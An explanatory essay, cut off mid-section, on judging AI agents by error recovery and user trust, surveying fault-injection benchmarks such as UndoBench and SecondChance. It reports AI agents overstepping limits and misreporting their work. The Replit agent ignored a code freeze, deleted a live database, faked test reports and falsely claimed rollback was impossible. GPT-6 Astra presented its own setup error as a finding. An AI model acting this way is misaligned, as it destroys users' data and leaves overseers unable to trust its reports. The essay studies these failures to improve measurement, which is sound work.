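# Error Recovery and User Trust as Measures of AI System Quality

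## What do capability benchmarks leave out?

Developers and buyers mostly compare AI systems by *capability benchmarks*. A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored by the share that a system gets right. Some researchers and product teams also want to judge systems by error recovery and user trust. Error recovery is whether a system repairs the damage, finishes the job and tells the user after it makes a mistake. User trust is how far people expect a system to help them when they cannot be sure of the outcome. A related question is whether they follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Both measures matter more now that many AI systems work as *agents*, which use tools such as a browser, files or a database over many steps, because an agent can do damage as well as give wrong answers.

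### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a company's live database and then gave the owner, Jason Lemkin, false information about getting the data back. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, was making an app on Replit, where users describe a program in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) traces his posts. On July 12 he reported building a prototype in a few hours. By July 17 he had incurred $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days and did not mind. On July 18 he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs all day with invented data and false test reports.

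Lemkin had ordered a code freeze before the deletion, meaning nothing in the live product was to change. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters in its own account of the incident. The agent still had direct access to the live data because Replit apps at the time used a single database for both testing and real customers. After some of its queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands without asking and wiped 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

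When Lemkin questioned the agent, it acknowledged that it had run the commands without permission, though only "when pushed", according to Tom's Hardware. It also falsely told him that it had destroyed every earlier version of the data and that Replit's rollback feature could not restore databases. Replit's quick-start documentation, which The Stack quotes, said that a rollback discards everything after a chosen checkpoint, including "any database changes". Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

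The reports disagree about how the data was recovered. Fortune (2025) writes that Lemkin recovered it manually, while a Fast Company article, excerpted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports no rollback, but Lemkin's own follow-up post, which LatestLY reproduces, confirms that "the rollback did work." Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called this "unacceptable". He also said that the company had backups, as California Insider reports, and offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025). The wording of the agent's messages comes from Lemkin's screenshots.

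It is less clear why the agent gave the false answer. SaaStr describes an attempt at concealment, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks, which would be enough to explain a wrong answer about them. The agent's own explanation, that it "panicked", does not help much, because a language model generated it when a user demanded an explanation, and it is not a log of what caused the commands. Anyone can check that the statement was false and that a user who believed it would have given up on data that still existed, and these facts matter more for measurement than the motive.

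### What a success rate counts

Suppose Lemkin's project had been a task in a capability benchmark. An agent achieves *task success* if it passes the benchmark's final check, which here might be that the app runs and all the customer records are present. The agent would fail this check before the rollback and pass it afterward, but neither result would show the deletion, the ignored warnings or the false answer.

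The loss comes from the arithmetic. With $n$ tasks, and $s_i$ equal to 1 if the system passes task $i$ and 0 if it does not, the benchmark score is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i .$$

Each task counts as a one or a zero in the score $S$. Take two imaginary agents that each pass 80 tasks out of 100, and so score 80%. When the first agent fails, it stops, leaves the files as it found them and reports that it could not finish. When the second fails, it has usually overwritten something, and it reports success. The agents may also differ on the tasks they pass. One may make no errors in its 80, while the other makes an error in 30 of them and repairs each one before the final check. A reader who has only $S$ cannot tell which errors an agent made, whether anyone repaired them, or whether the user ever learned of them.

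This differs from the usual complaint that benchmarks measure capability badly. In *Beyond the leaderboard*, an article for IBM, Brodsky grants that benchmarks give a reproducible comparison on a shared task, then lists the familiar objections: models may have seen the test questions during training, and many questions resemble trivia more than anything a person would ask at work. Newer, more realistic questions would answer those objections but would not fix the problem with $S$, because a benchmark that scores only the final result still gives a one or a zero, however realistic the task.

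### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has data on how much a good aggregate score can miss in practice, because it both maintains a broad capability score and tests models on its own staff's work. Its score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks into one number for general capability (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, set a record of 174 on the index.

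For the other test, Epoch takes tasks that its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the output against a *rubric*, a list of what it would expect from a human colleague's work. A model's score is the share of rubric items that its output meets. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results for six models. None met the employee standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of the index.

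The reverse happened in an earlier round, when two models differed on the index but scored the same on the work. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports a score of 65% for both. On the index, Astra had 169 and Fable 5.1 had 166, and Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that Astra was the more capable of the two at 99%.

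Neither result is large. The eleven tasks are a small sample and all come from one organization, whose preferences shape the rubric. A law firm or a hospital might rank the same models differently. I still think the gap is decent evidence that an index built from many benchmarks omits something that matters at work. But the rubric grades finished output and doesn't directly measure error recovery or user trust, so the gap isn't evidence that either of these is what the index omits.

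Some of the individual failures do bear on recovery, though. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the cap on how much text each could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' capabilities, although its own setup had caused them. A person who spotted the mistake would have raised the cap and rerun the experiment. In the November round, Hong found that models tended to rely on their first attempts at research tasks and preferred their own output to better human work. A system that overrates its own output has little reason to go back and fix it.

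The evidence on trust is more anecdotal. In the blog post *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that user feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was mostly negative despite the model's very high intelligence, and that it had trouble working out what a user wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at the release that work remained on making the models "nice to work with". Mowshowitz's judgement is one commentator's reading of scattered reactions, and users can dislike a product without distrusting it. Still, it suggests that users were reacting to something other than a benchmark score.

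### Two proposals

The first proposal is to score a system on what it does after an error, whether the error is its own or one the tester gives it. This proposal comes mainly from people who build and study agents. The engineer Jack Vanlightly asked what happens after AI goes wrong, and discussed the Replit deletion alongside a second case from the same weeks, in which Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, deleted the files of a user named Anurag Gupta. Researchers have since developed tests to address the question. SecondChance examines how agents recover from their own errors, and a group at Princeton has proposed reliability metrics to report alongside an agent's accuracy. The reasoning is that nobody expects agents to stop making errors altogether, and that the harm from an error depends a good deal on what happens in the minutes after it.

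The second proposal, from human-computer interaction researchers and product teams, is to judge a system by whether its users trust it, or by whether they rely on it when they should. They reason that an AI system's output often does nothing until a person accepts it, so accuracy is wasted if users reject correct answers, and harm results if they accept wrong ones. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told Brodsky that evaluators should test the "dyad" of AI and user, not the AI alone, because problems arise in the interaction, especially over several turns of conversation. Sap did not ask for a trust score as such. Vivek Sunkara, a product manager at the bank Citi, does ask for one in Communications of the ACM's *Stop Measuring AI Like Software*. One of his five dimensions for evaluating AI products is human-AI interaction, which consists of usability, trust and user adoption.

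Around 2022, a Microsoft research team was developing PeopleLens, smart glasses that helped blind children follow who was around them by announcing people's names and positions in spatial sound. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes how the team came to distrust its accuracy figures. The glasses combined a state-of-the-art model for locating people in an image with a face-recognition model that had scored above 90% in earlier tests. The combined system recognized 10% of the people present in realistic footage, where people did not always face the camera.

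The team then wrote a scorecard of ten metrics and found two the most useful. One was the time between a person coming into view and the wearer hearing their name, since the device was meant to let a child say hello first. The other was the number of *repeat false positives*, in which the system made a false identification in three or more video frames in a row. The team counted repeats because the system corrected single misidentifications by itself, usually before they could affect the wearer. Missed identifications also mattered less than expected, because the glasses gave feedback about where a face was. A child whose camera pointed at someone's chest could look up and let the system try again. Hearing the name of a person who had already left did confuse users, however, and the team concluded that its assessments had to focus on that.

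An ordinary accuracy figure gives all of these errors the same weight. The PeopleLens team weighted them by whether the system, alone or with the child, would correct them. The team was judging its own prototype, though, and a wrong name for a fraction of a second does almost no harm, unlike a deleted database. Weighting errors by whether they will be corrected carries over to agents more easily than tolerating single errors does.

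Both proposals keep capability benchmarks. Sunkara writes that he is building on the traditional measures, and the Microsoft team kept aggregate accuracy for the early stages of development. Recovery tests are also benchmarks, with fixed tasks and a scoring rule, but a task may start after something has gone wrong, and the score depends on how the agent responds. Some existing benchmarks are already partly like this. Brodsky describes IBM's MTRAG, which includes unanswerable questions to test whether a model makes up an answer, and Amazon's SWE-PolyBench, which scores whether a coding agent finds the right files to change as well as whether its code works. Measuring trust differs more from existing benchmarks because it requires people.

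### Terms

The terms in this debate are ambiguous. Sunkara's heading, for instance, puts trust, which is an attitude, next to adoption, which is a behavior, though one can change without the other. The Replit case is enough to clarify most of these terms.

An *error* is a wrong action by the system, or the wrong state that action leaves behind, whether or not the task later succeeds. The deletion was an error even though the data was recovered, and so was the false answer about rollback.

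A *fault* is something that goes wrong outside the system, such as a tool that times out or a reply that gets lost. The Replit case has one possible example, the queries that came back empty. This was a fault if the database malfunctioned, but another error if the agent wrote a bad query, and the published accounts do not settle which. The shared database is also hard to classify because it was outside the agent but inside Replit's product. Whether it counts as an outside problem depends on which of the two is being tested, and an evaluator has to decide that before scoring anything.

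*Correction* means undoing or repairing the specific effect of an error. The rollback corrected the deletion, but the customer performed it, after the agent had advised that it was impossible. An evaluator who scores only the agent would therefore record no correction, while one who scores the whole product, including the customer's use of it, would record a success.

*Complete recovery* is correction plus everything else the situation requires: finishing the task, doing no new damage and telling the user, which is called *disclosure*. The rollback can correct an error without achieving complete recovery. According to Replit's documentation, it discards every change since the checkpoint, including the user's edits, so it can restore a database and destroy the user's later work in the same step. The agent disclosed the deletion only when questioned, and in the same exchange it misinformed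 Lemkin about the remedy.

*Trust* is a user's attitude that a system will help them where the outcome is uncertain. Lemkin's trust was high on July 17, but after the deletion he wrote that he "will never trust @Replit again". *Trustworthiness* is the set of properties that would justify such an attitude, and it can change without the attitude changing. According to SaaStr, within 72 hours Masad announced separate databases for development and live use, with the agent confined to the development database by default, and gave the agent access to the rollback documentation. Those changes made the product more trustworthy in some respects, regardless of how Lemkin felt about it. Its ability to enforce a code freeze changed little, and SaaStr doubted that even the new planning-only mode would truly do so.

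*Reliance* is what the user does, such as following a system's advice or letting it act unchecked. Lemkin was using Replit again on July 19, a day after the deletion, so an evaluator who counted active users would have missed the collapse in his trust. *Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. *Overreliance* is accepting wrong output, and Lemkin came close to it with the agent's claim about rollback. He told Fortune that, knowing what he had since learned, he "would have challenged that". *Underreliance* is rejecting correct output. A user who had learned to disbelieve everything the agent wrote would have tried the rollback sooner, but would also have dismissed its true admission that it had deleted the database.

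## How is recovery tested by causing faults on purpose?

In *fault injection*, a tester causes a fault on purpose and compares the result with a run in which every tool worked. No such comparison exists for the Replit agent, which deleted a database after some of its queries came back empty. Nobody knows what it would have done if the queries had returned data, because nobody can rerun the incident with the same agent and instructions. Engineers have long used fault injection to test operating systems, device drivers and distributed systems, and researchers now use it to test AI agents.

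The tester first runs a task without faults and records whether the agent passes, then resets the environment and runs the task again, making one or more tool calls fail. The first run is needed because an agent that fails when there is a fault might have failed anyway. Because the tester causes the faults, the tester can also give every agent the same ones, which is harder to arrange with errors that agents make themselves.

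### A ratio near its ceiling

The simplest measure divides one success rate by the other. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define fault robustness, one of their twelve reliability metrics, as

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right),$$

where $\text{Acc}_0$ is the share of tasks an agent passes in clean runs and $\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}$ is the share it passes with faults. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. The cap means that an agent which happens to do better with faults scores 1.

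This Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and the group used the 26 tasks that earlier researchers had verified. Each API or tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault. The paper calls these API, authentication and tool-calling faults, though its list of seven fault types has no authentication failure. In that list, timeouts make up 30% of faults, server errors 25%, rate limits 20% and network failures 15%, and the rest are truncated, malformed or empty replies.

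Most models scored close to the maximum. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averages the two benchmarks, and 12 of its 15 agents score at least 0.95 for fault robustness. Eight score a perfect 1.00, and the lowest scores 0.81. On GAIA alone, 14 of the 15 reach 0.95, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page. The exception scores 0.62 and appears to be GPT-5.2, judging by how the two sets of scores average out. On τ-bench, however, GPT-5.2 scores 1.000, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle genuine technical failures gracefully, but note that they tested only some of the disruptions an agent could meet.

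I would be wary of reading much into the ceiling, partly because few faults may have reached the agents. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues print, the program that injects a fault also retries the call, up to three times, before it returns an error to the agent. The retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If the code they ran works the same way, the probability that a given call returns a fault to the agent is

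$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021,$$

or about 2%. An agent that makes ten calls would then see a fault in only about 19% of its runs, and an agent with no ability to recover could still score above 0.8.

The ratio is also noisy for weak agents. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page shows 20.5% accuracy on τ-bench and a fault robustness of 1.000, the same robustness as GPT-5.2, which passes 60.3% of the tasks. This is partly intended, since the ratio is supposed to separate robustness from capability. But 20.5% of 26 tasks is about five, so gaining or losing one task changes the ratio by almost a fifth, and the cap hides any lucky gain. Claude 3.5 Haiku is one of the few models below the cap on τ-bench, at 0.806 on Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page. Its accuracy is 42.3%, so the shortfall is about two tasks.

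Most of the faults were also ones that a simple retry can fix. If a web search times out, the agent can safely search again. GAIA checks only the final answer, so a harmful side effect along the way wouldn't lower the score.

### The payment that went through

Retrying is dangerous when the first call worked. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to renew a subscription. The service charges the account, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, a fault called a *lost acknowledgement*. The agent sees a timeout, as it might if the service had never received the request. If the agent retries, the customer pays twice.

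The main experiment in *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests recovery from a deliberately lost acknowledgement in 12 workflows, including a wire transfer, a database migration and a pager alert to an engineer. Each trial is a pair of runs, one clean and one with the lost acknowledgement. Both start from the same state and use the same *seed*, a number that fixes the random choices. One automatic check inspects the final state of the environment. Another reads a log of every change the agent's calls made, so it can catch a repeated action, such as a second charge. A run passes only if it produces every required effect exactly once.

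The main study used two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, with about 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. The researchers ran each model in two agent frameworks with three recovery methods and 20 seeds, for a total of $12 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 20 = 2{,}880$ pairs.

For pair $i$, let $C_i = 1$ if the clean run succeeds and $F_i = 1$ if the faulted run succeeds, and let both be 0 otherwise. There were 2,406 clean successes, a rate of 83.5%. There were 1,124 successes under the fault, so the unconditional recovery rate was

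$$P(F=1) = \frac{1{,}124}{2{,}880} = 39.0\%.$$

This figure mixes two kinds of failure. In 474 pairs the agent could not do the task even when nothing went wrong, and those pairs say little about recovery. The *conditional recovery rate* leaves them out:

$$P(F=1 \mid C=1) = \frac{\sum_i C_i F_i}{\sum_i C_i} = \frac{1{,}124}{2{,}406} = 46.7\%.$$

The numerator is still 1,124 because every success under the fault came from a pair whose clean run also succeeded. So when these agents could do a task, a single lost confirmation made them fail it more than half the time.

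### When the two measures part

The Princeton ratio would also give 0.467 on these counts. To see when the two measures differ, split the faulted successes by whether the clean run succeeded:

$$\frac{\sum_i F_i}{\sum_i C_i} = \frac{\sum_i C_i F_i}{\sum_i C_i} + \frac{\sum_i (1-C_i) F_i}{\sum_i C_i}.$$

The left side is the ratio before its cap, and the first term on the right is the conditional rate. The last term counts pairs in which the agent failed the clean run but passed the faulted one. The main study had no such pairs. When Sah and colleagues later tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with simple retries, it passed 389 clean runs and 83 faulted ones. It passed both runs in 82 pairs, so the ratio is 21.3% and the conditional rate is 21.1%. With another recovery method, it passed 384 clean runs and 134 faulted ones, including both runs in 128 pairs, so the ratio is 34.9% and the conditional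 rate is 33.3%.

These differences are small, but an erratic agent would produce a large one. Imagine an agent that passes any task half the time, at random, and a fault that has no effect on it. Out of 100 tasks, it passes about 50 without the fault and about 50 with it, so the ratio is about 1. But with the fault it passes only about 25 of the 50 tasks it passed without it, so the conditional rate is about 50%. The conditional rate counts ordinary inconsistency as failure to recover. The ratio can mislead in the other direction, because lucky passes on some tasks can offset failures that the fault caused on others.

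Using the same seed for both runs reduces this problem but can't eliminate it for commercial models, because their providers don't guarantee the same output twice. Sah and colleagues found that, in the follow-up experiments they audited, the prompts matched up to the fault in every pair with a clean success, but the model's output could still vary after that point.

### What idempotency keys changed

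The basic recovery method in UndoBench, *naive retry*, sends the same call again after any error, up to three times. It produced duplicate effects in 512 of 960 trials (53.3%). It recovered 42.8% of the pairs with a clean success.

A second method attaches an *idempotency key* to each call that changes something. The key is a short code computed from the task, the tool and the arguments, so a repeated call has the same key as the original. A server that supports keys detects the repeat and doesn't run it again. With keys, conditional recovery rose to 53.5% and duplicates fell to 45.4% of trials.

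The modest average hides very different results for individual workflows, because only three of the twelve had a server that checked the keys:

| Workflow | What stops a duplicate | Conditional recovery, naive retry | Conditional recovery, with keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription renewal | Server checks keys | 40.0% | 100% |
| Wire transfer | Server checks keys | 65.0% | 100% |
| Database migration | Database rejects a repeat | 52.1% | 72.9% |
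| Switching traffic to a new cloud service | A repeat overwrites the same setting | 100% | 100% |
| Renewing a customer's service tier | Nothing | 0% | 0% |

In five workflows with no protection, all 400 trials with keys still produced duplicates. The database migration improved, but Sah and colleagues warn against crediting the keys alone, because the database itself blocks a repeated migration.

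The overall 46.7% therefore depends heavily on which workflows the researchers chose. If more of the twelve servers had checked keys, the same models would have scored higher. The 2,880 pairs are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because running a workflow with 20 seeds improves the estimate for that workflow but doesn't add another workflow to the sample. When Sah and colleagues allowed for this, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of keys ran from 0 to 24.2 percentage points, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

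A third method keeps a local journal of the agent's calls. It recovered 43.9%, about the same as naive retry. The journal can record that the agent sent a request, but not whether the server acted on it.

### Larger models and the timing of the fault

Sah and colleagues repeated the experiment with two larger models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. With naive retry, they passed 81.0% and 77.1% of clean runs. Their conditional recovery rates were 21.1% and 21.9%, about half that of the small models, and they produced duplicates in 65.6% and 51.3% of trials. The confidence intervals for recovery are very wide (for GLM-5.2, from 0% to 50%), so this is poor evidence that larger models recover worse. It does show that the gap between passing clean runs and recovering from faults also occurs in larger models.

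It is less clear how much of the gap, if any, is due to the models. Naive retry is a fixed rule for responding to errors, and a better model can do little to stop that rule from repeating a payment. In a further experiment, the researchers left the two larger models unchanged and made the servers in all twelve workflows recognize repeated requests. Conditional recovery rose to 97.2% (741 of 762), with no duplicates in 960 trials. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 came from invalid responses before the agent had called any tool. In the other four, the server blocked the duplicate, but the model failed to complete a later step.

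Swapping the server can move the recovery score from 33% to 97% with the same model. This is good news for anyone building such a system, but it makes recovery harder to use as a measure of the model, because the score reflects the whole system.

The researchers also varied when the fault occurred. If the connection failed before the server had changed anything, naive retry recovered 78.4% of the tasks that the two larger models could do, compared with 21.5% when it failed after the change. Failures before the change led to no duplicates among those tasks, because the server had not yet done anything that a retry could repeat.

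Faults in the middle of a change were harder to recover from. Sah and colleagues could test these on four workflows that make several changes in sequence. Naive retry, keys and the local journal all recovered 0%. A fourth method, which checks whether the change went through before it retries, recovered 25.9%. All of these recoveries came from the cloud workflow, where the agent could see that the new service was already running and switch the traffic to it. In a software-release workflow, a leftover lock file blocked the next command, and the method could identify the problem but had no permitted way to remove the file.

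Checking first also helped after a lost acknowledgement, raising recovery on the same four workflows from 43.1% to 75.0%. In some other workflows the agent had no way to check, so the method did not retry. It scored 100% on these, but only because the change has always gone through in a lost-acknowledgement test. In real use it sometimes hasn't, and an agent that never retried would leave some bills unpaid. A fair test needs both cases, and ideally would give credit to an agent that tells the user it can't be sure. UndoBench's main measures cover finishing the task and avoiding new damage, but not whether the agent discloses this uncertainty.

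### When the agent needs another route

In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of recovery by permanently disabling a tool and checking whether the agent could find another way to finish the task.

The benchmark has 830 test questions about the contents of databases and 4,450 functions for looking up data. Every question has at least two solutions. For example, an agent asked for the employees who report to a manager named Shelley, with their salaries, might call one function that answers directly. Or it might call one function to find Shelley's employee number and another to find her staff from that number. The functions have uninformative names such as "function_987", so the agent has to search their descriptions to find the ones it needs.

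In the faulted condition, the first suitable function that the agent tries stops working. The error message is explicit: the function is unavailable, and the agent should try a different one. The other route remains open, so the question is still solvable. The table gives the published accuracies, with the Princeton ratio calculated from them:

| Model | Accuracy without the fault | Accuracy with the fault | Ratio |
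|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 0.55 |

These results are from 2025, and the models tested are now several generations old. Wang and colleagues left out the newest commercial models of the time because of the cost, and did not test reasoning models in detail. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would do today, but the study's design and its analysis of why the agents failed are still useful.

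The main difficulty was finding the other route. In 53% to 66% of failures, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When the researchers skipped the search and gave Qwen 2.5 only the three functions it needed, the fault did little harm, but the harm grew as they added irrelevant functions. Larger versions of Qwen and Llama generally answered more questions, but the fault still lowered accuracy at every size.

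The test itself probably causes some of the drop, because it disables the first suitable function the agent found and the agent must then find another route. Even an agent that understood the error message perfectly would have to search more than in the clean run. The ratio therefore measures both how the agent reacts to losing its first solution and how well it searches for a second, so a ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that the agent mishandled 40% of the errors.

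Wang and colleagues also removed every correct function to test whether agents would recognize that a task was impossible. Llama 3.3 gave up fairly readily, while Qwen 2.5 tended to keep trying until it ran out of turns, a difference that a success rate would not show because both outcomes count as failures.

### Why one study finds a ceiling and another a gap

Differences between the models tested don't explain the disagreement. The Princeton group tested some of the strongest models of early 2026, whereas UndoBench's main study used two small ones and Hell or High Water used models from 2025 or earlier. But Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, got a perfect fault score in the Princeton tests, while the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a large gap in UndoBench.

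The type of fault explains more. Most of the Princeton faults are *announced*, meaning that the tool reports a server error or a rate limit, so it is clear that the request failed. They are also temporary, so retrying usually works. A lost acknowledgement is *ambiguous* because the same timeout could mean that the payment failed or went through, and the right response depends on which happened.

The best evidence for this is a comparison within UndoBench, which isolates the effect of the fault better than any comparison between separate studies can. The same two models attempted the same workflows with the same retry rule, and moving the fault from before the change to after it cut conditional recovery from 78.4% to 21.5%. Even the higher rate is well below the Princeton ceiling. Some of that remaining difference may come from the conditional rate's sensitivity to inconsistent runs or from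 the retries built into the Princeton injector, but nobody has run both protocols on the same agents to find out.

Ambiguity can't explain the gap in *Hell or High Water*, because its error message is very clear. The fault is permanent, so retrying won't help and the agent must make a new plan. An agent could be excellent at replanning and still charge a customer twice, or avoid double charges but replan badly. I don't think a single "fault robustness" score means much without a description of the faults.

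### Do conditional rates compare models on different tasks?

A serious problem with ranking models by the conditional rate is that each model is scored only on the tasks it passed in the clean run, which may differ between models. Suppose model A passes ten tasks in the clean run and recovers on the five easiest. Model B passes only those five and recovers on all of them. The conditional rate is 50% for A and 100% for B. Both models recovered on the same five tasks, and A's rate is lower only because it also passed five harder tasks in the clean run.

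The usual remedy is to compare models only on tasks that both can do. Sah and colleagues did this for their two small models, using ten workflows that both could complete often enough. The 8-billion-parameter model recovered in 44.5% of cases and the 3-billion-parameter model in 54.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. This only partly solves the problem, because they matched workflows but not individual trials, so one model may have passed a workflow under conditions where the other failed.

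UndoBench matched individual trials for its other main comparisons, and the results held up. Across 743 trials with a clean success in both conditions, recovery was 79.0% when the fault came before the change and 21.7% when it came after. Across 738 matched trials, extending key support to every server raised recovery from 33.3% to 98.6%. The objection therefore barely weakens UndoBench's findings about timing and keys, which compare the same models under different conditions. It matters much more for a leaderboard that ranks different models.

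Matching has a drawback on a leaderboard, because each added model can only shrink the set of tasks that all of them pass, and a weak model can shrink it a lot. The comparison then rests on the easiest tasks, which may not be the ones a buyer cares about. The unconditional rate avoids this by scoring every model on every task, but it mixes recovery with capability. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent may want that mixture, since a customer whose order failed doesn't care whether poor recovery or poor capability caused it.

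Publishing the counts behind both rates would let readers choose between them, but duplicate effects need to be reported separately, over all trials. UndoBench's main study included one storage workflow that no agent completed in a clean run, so that workflow has no conditional recovery rate. Agents using idempotency keys still produced duplicate effects in 36 of their 80 faulted attempts at it.

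## How is recovery from an agent's own errors tested?

When a tester injects a fault, every agent faces the same problem, and the tool usually reports an error. When an agent makes its own mistake, the tool usually doesn't report one. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that turns on roaming for the wrong phone line. The tool returns a success message because it did what the agent asked.

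Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, measured how long such errors stay hidden. They studied *computer-use agents*, which operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, on 184 long tasks, and collected 619 failed attempts. The error that caused an attempt to fail stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% of these errors became visible only at the final step. In one attempt, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real payment profiles and made up charges at step 14. Fifty steps later, the made-up charges were in both a saved memo and a draft post, so editing the post would not have fixed the memo.

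Agents also make different errors, which makes their recovery rates hard to compare. Hu and colleagues had each model resume from states saved from its own failures. GPT 5.5 recovered from 21.7% of its saved states and Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.7%. This doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.8 recovers better, because GPT 5.5 had failed only 27 attempts, compared with 51 for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT 5.5 had probably avoided the easier errors and was left with harder ones to recover from.

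### Starting every agent from the same error

Testers usually use a *shared checkpoint*. They save the history and the state of the environment after an error, then have different agents continue from that point. *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from the agent developer Letta, describes an early version of this test. GPT-4o-mini attempted command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark, and stronger models took over the attempts that failed. Their average success rate was 26.3% from a clean start and 11.2% from the failed states. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest from a clean start, at 34.8%, but ranked third at recovery. GPT-5 ranked first at recovery, although it scored 20.2% from a clean start.

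The drop may overstate the damage, since the tasks that GPT-4o-mini failed were probably harder than average. Letta also ran a more informative test, which varied how much the new agent inherited. Agents that received only the altered environment did worse than agents with a clean start. Those that were also given a summary of the earlier actions did worse still, and those given the full record did worst.

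The main drawback of shared checkpoints is that most agents inherit a history that another model wrote, and some of the difficulty may come from reading it. Hu and colleagues avoided this by letting each agent resume its own work, but this gave up the common starting point. Agents can sometimes overcome the handicap. After training on examples of recovery, a small Qwen model recovered from 14.9% of the states in which the much stronger Kimi-K3 had failed, while Kimi-K3 itself recovered from 12.0%.

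### How SecondChance works

SecondChance is the most thorough test of this kind so far. Ten open-weight models first attempted 487 tasks from three existing benchmarks, producing 4,568 usable episodes. In τ²-bench, the agent provides telecom or banking support to a simulated customer. BFCL has scripted sequences of requests that require tool calls, and AppWorld has tasks that span several personal apps.

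An automatic screen replayed every episode, including the successful ones, and flagged 1,886 changes that differed from the reference solution. Dokme and colleagues then used a fixed procedure to select 129 checkpoints: 38 from τ²-bench, 37 from BFCL and 54 from AppWorld. The procedure balanced the kinds of error and did not use later agents' results. Each checkpoint contains one detected error that still needs repair.

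Twelve models then continued from the checkpoints. The ten open-weight models ran all 129, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol ran only the 75 from τ²-bench and BFCL. Each model had one run per checkpoint at each of four levels of help, so the number of continuations is

$$4 \times (12 \times 75 + 10 \times 54) = 5{,}760.$$

Before testing any agent, the researchers also labeled each checkpoint by whether a fix exists. For 57 errors, the fix is *demonstrated*, meaning that they repaired the error using a permitted sequence of actions. For another 15, they found from the environment's code that no available operation could repair the error. The other 57 are *unknown*. The labels help distinguish agents that missed a fix from agents that had none available.

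The rule for complete recovery is strict. For BFCL and AppWorld, which have no live user, it is

$$R = C \times P \times T,$$

where each term is 1 or 0. $C$ is 1 if the error is corrected when the run ends, $P$ if everything the agent had to leave alone is intact, and $T$ if the original task passes. In τ²-bench, the agent must also achieve what the customer asked for, follow the company's policy, make no false claims and tell the customer about the error. It may do this before or after correcting the error, but a silent correction fails.

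### Roaming on the wrong line

An agent can face the roaming error with one of four levels of help. An *unaided* agent receives the conversation so far and continues it. A *notified* agent also reads that "an earlier action taken in this conversation was a mistake." A *localized* agent gets a note that identifies the mistaken tool call and its place in the conversation. A *plan-assisted* agent also learns what the call changed, a tested way to undo it and when to involve the customer.

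GPT-6.1-sol's responses count as complete recoveries both when it was given the error's location and when it was given a plan. With the location, it fixed the error and then told the customer, using 14 model calls. With a plan, it explained the error and asked permission before fixing it, which took 18 calls.

Other agents failed differently on telecom errors like this one. When given a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 τ²-bench errors but completed no recoveries, because it did not fulfill the customer's original request in any of the ten cases. Some agents that never fixed the error kept changing the same phone line, for example by turning roaming on again or buying data for it. On the τ²-bench checkpoints with a demonstrated fix, gpt-oss-20b made such changes in 26% of its runs.

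Whether an agent scores well can depend on whether it must ask before making a correction. In a supporting study, GPT-6.1-sol completed 32 of 54 recoveries when it knew the location, but only two of those 32 count under a stricter rule that requires the customer's prior consent. What users want from a repair is a separate question.

### Rare recoveries

Recovery was rare at every level of help. The table shows the share of runs that corrected the error and the share that met the full rule:

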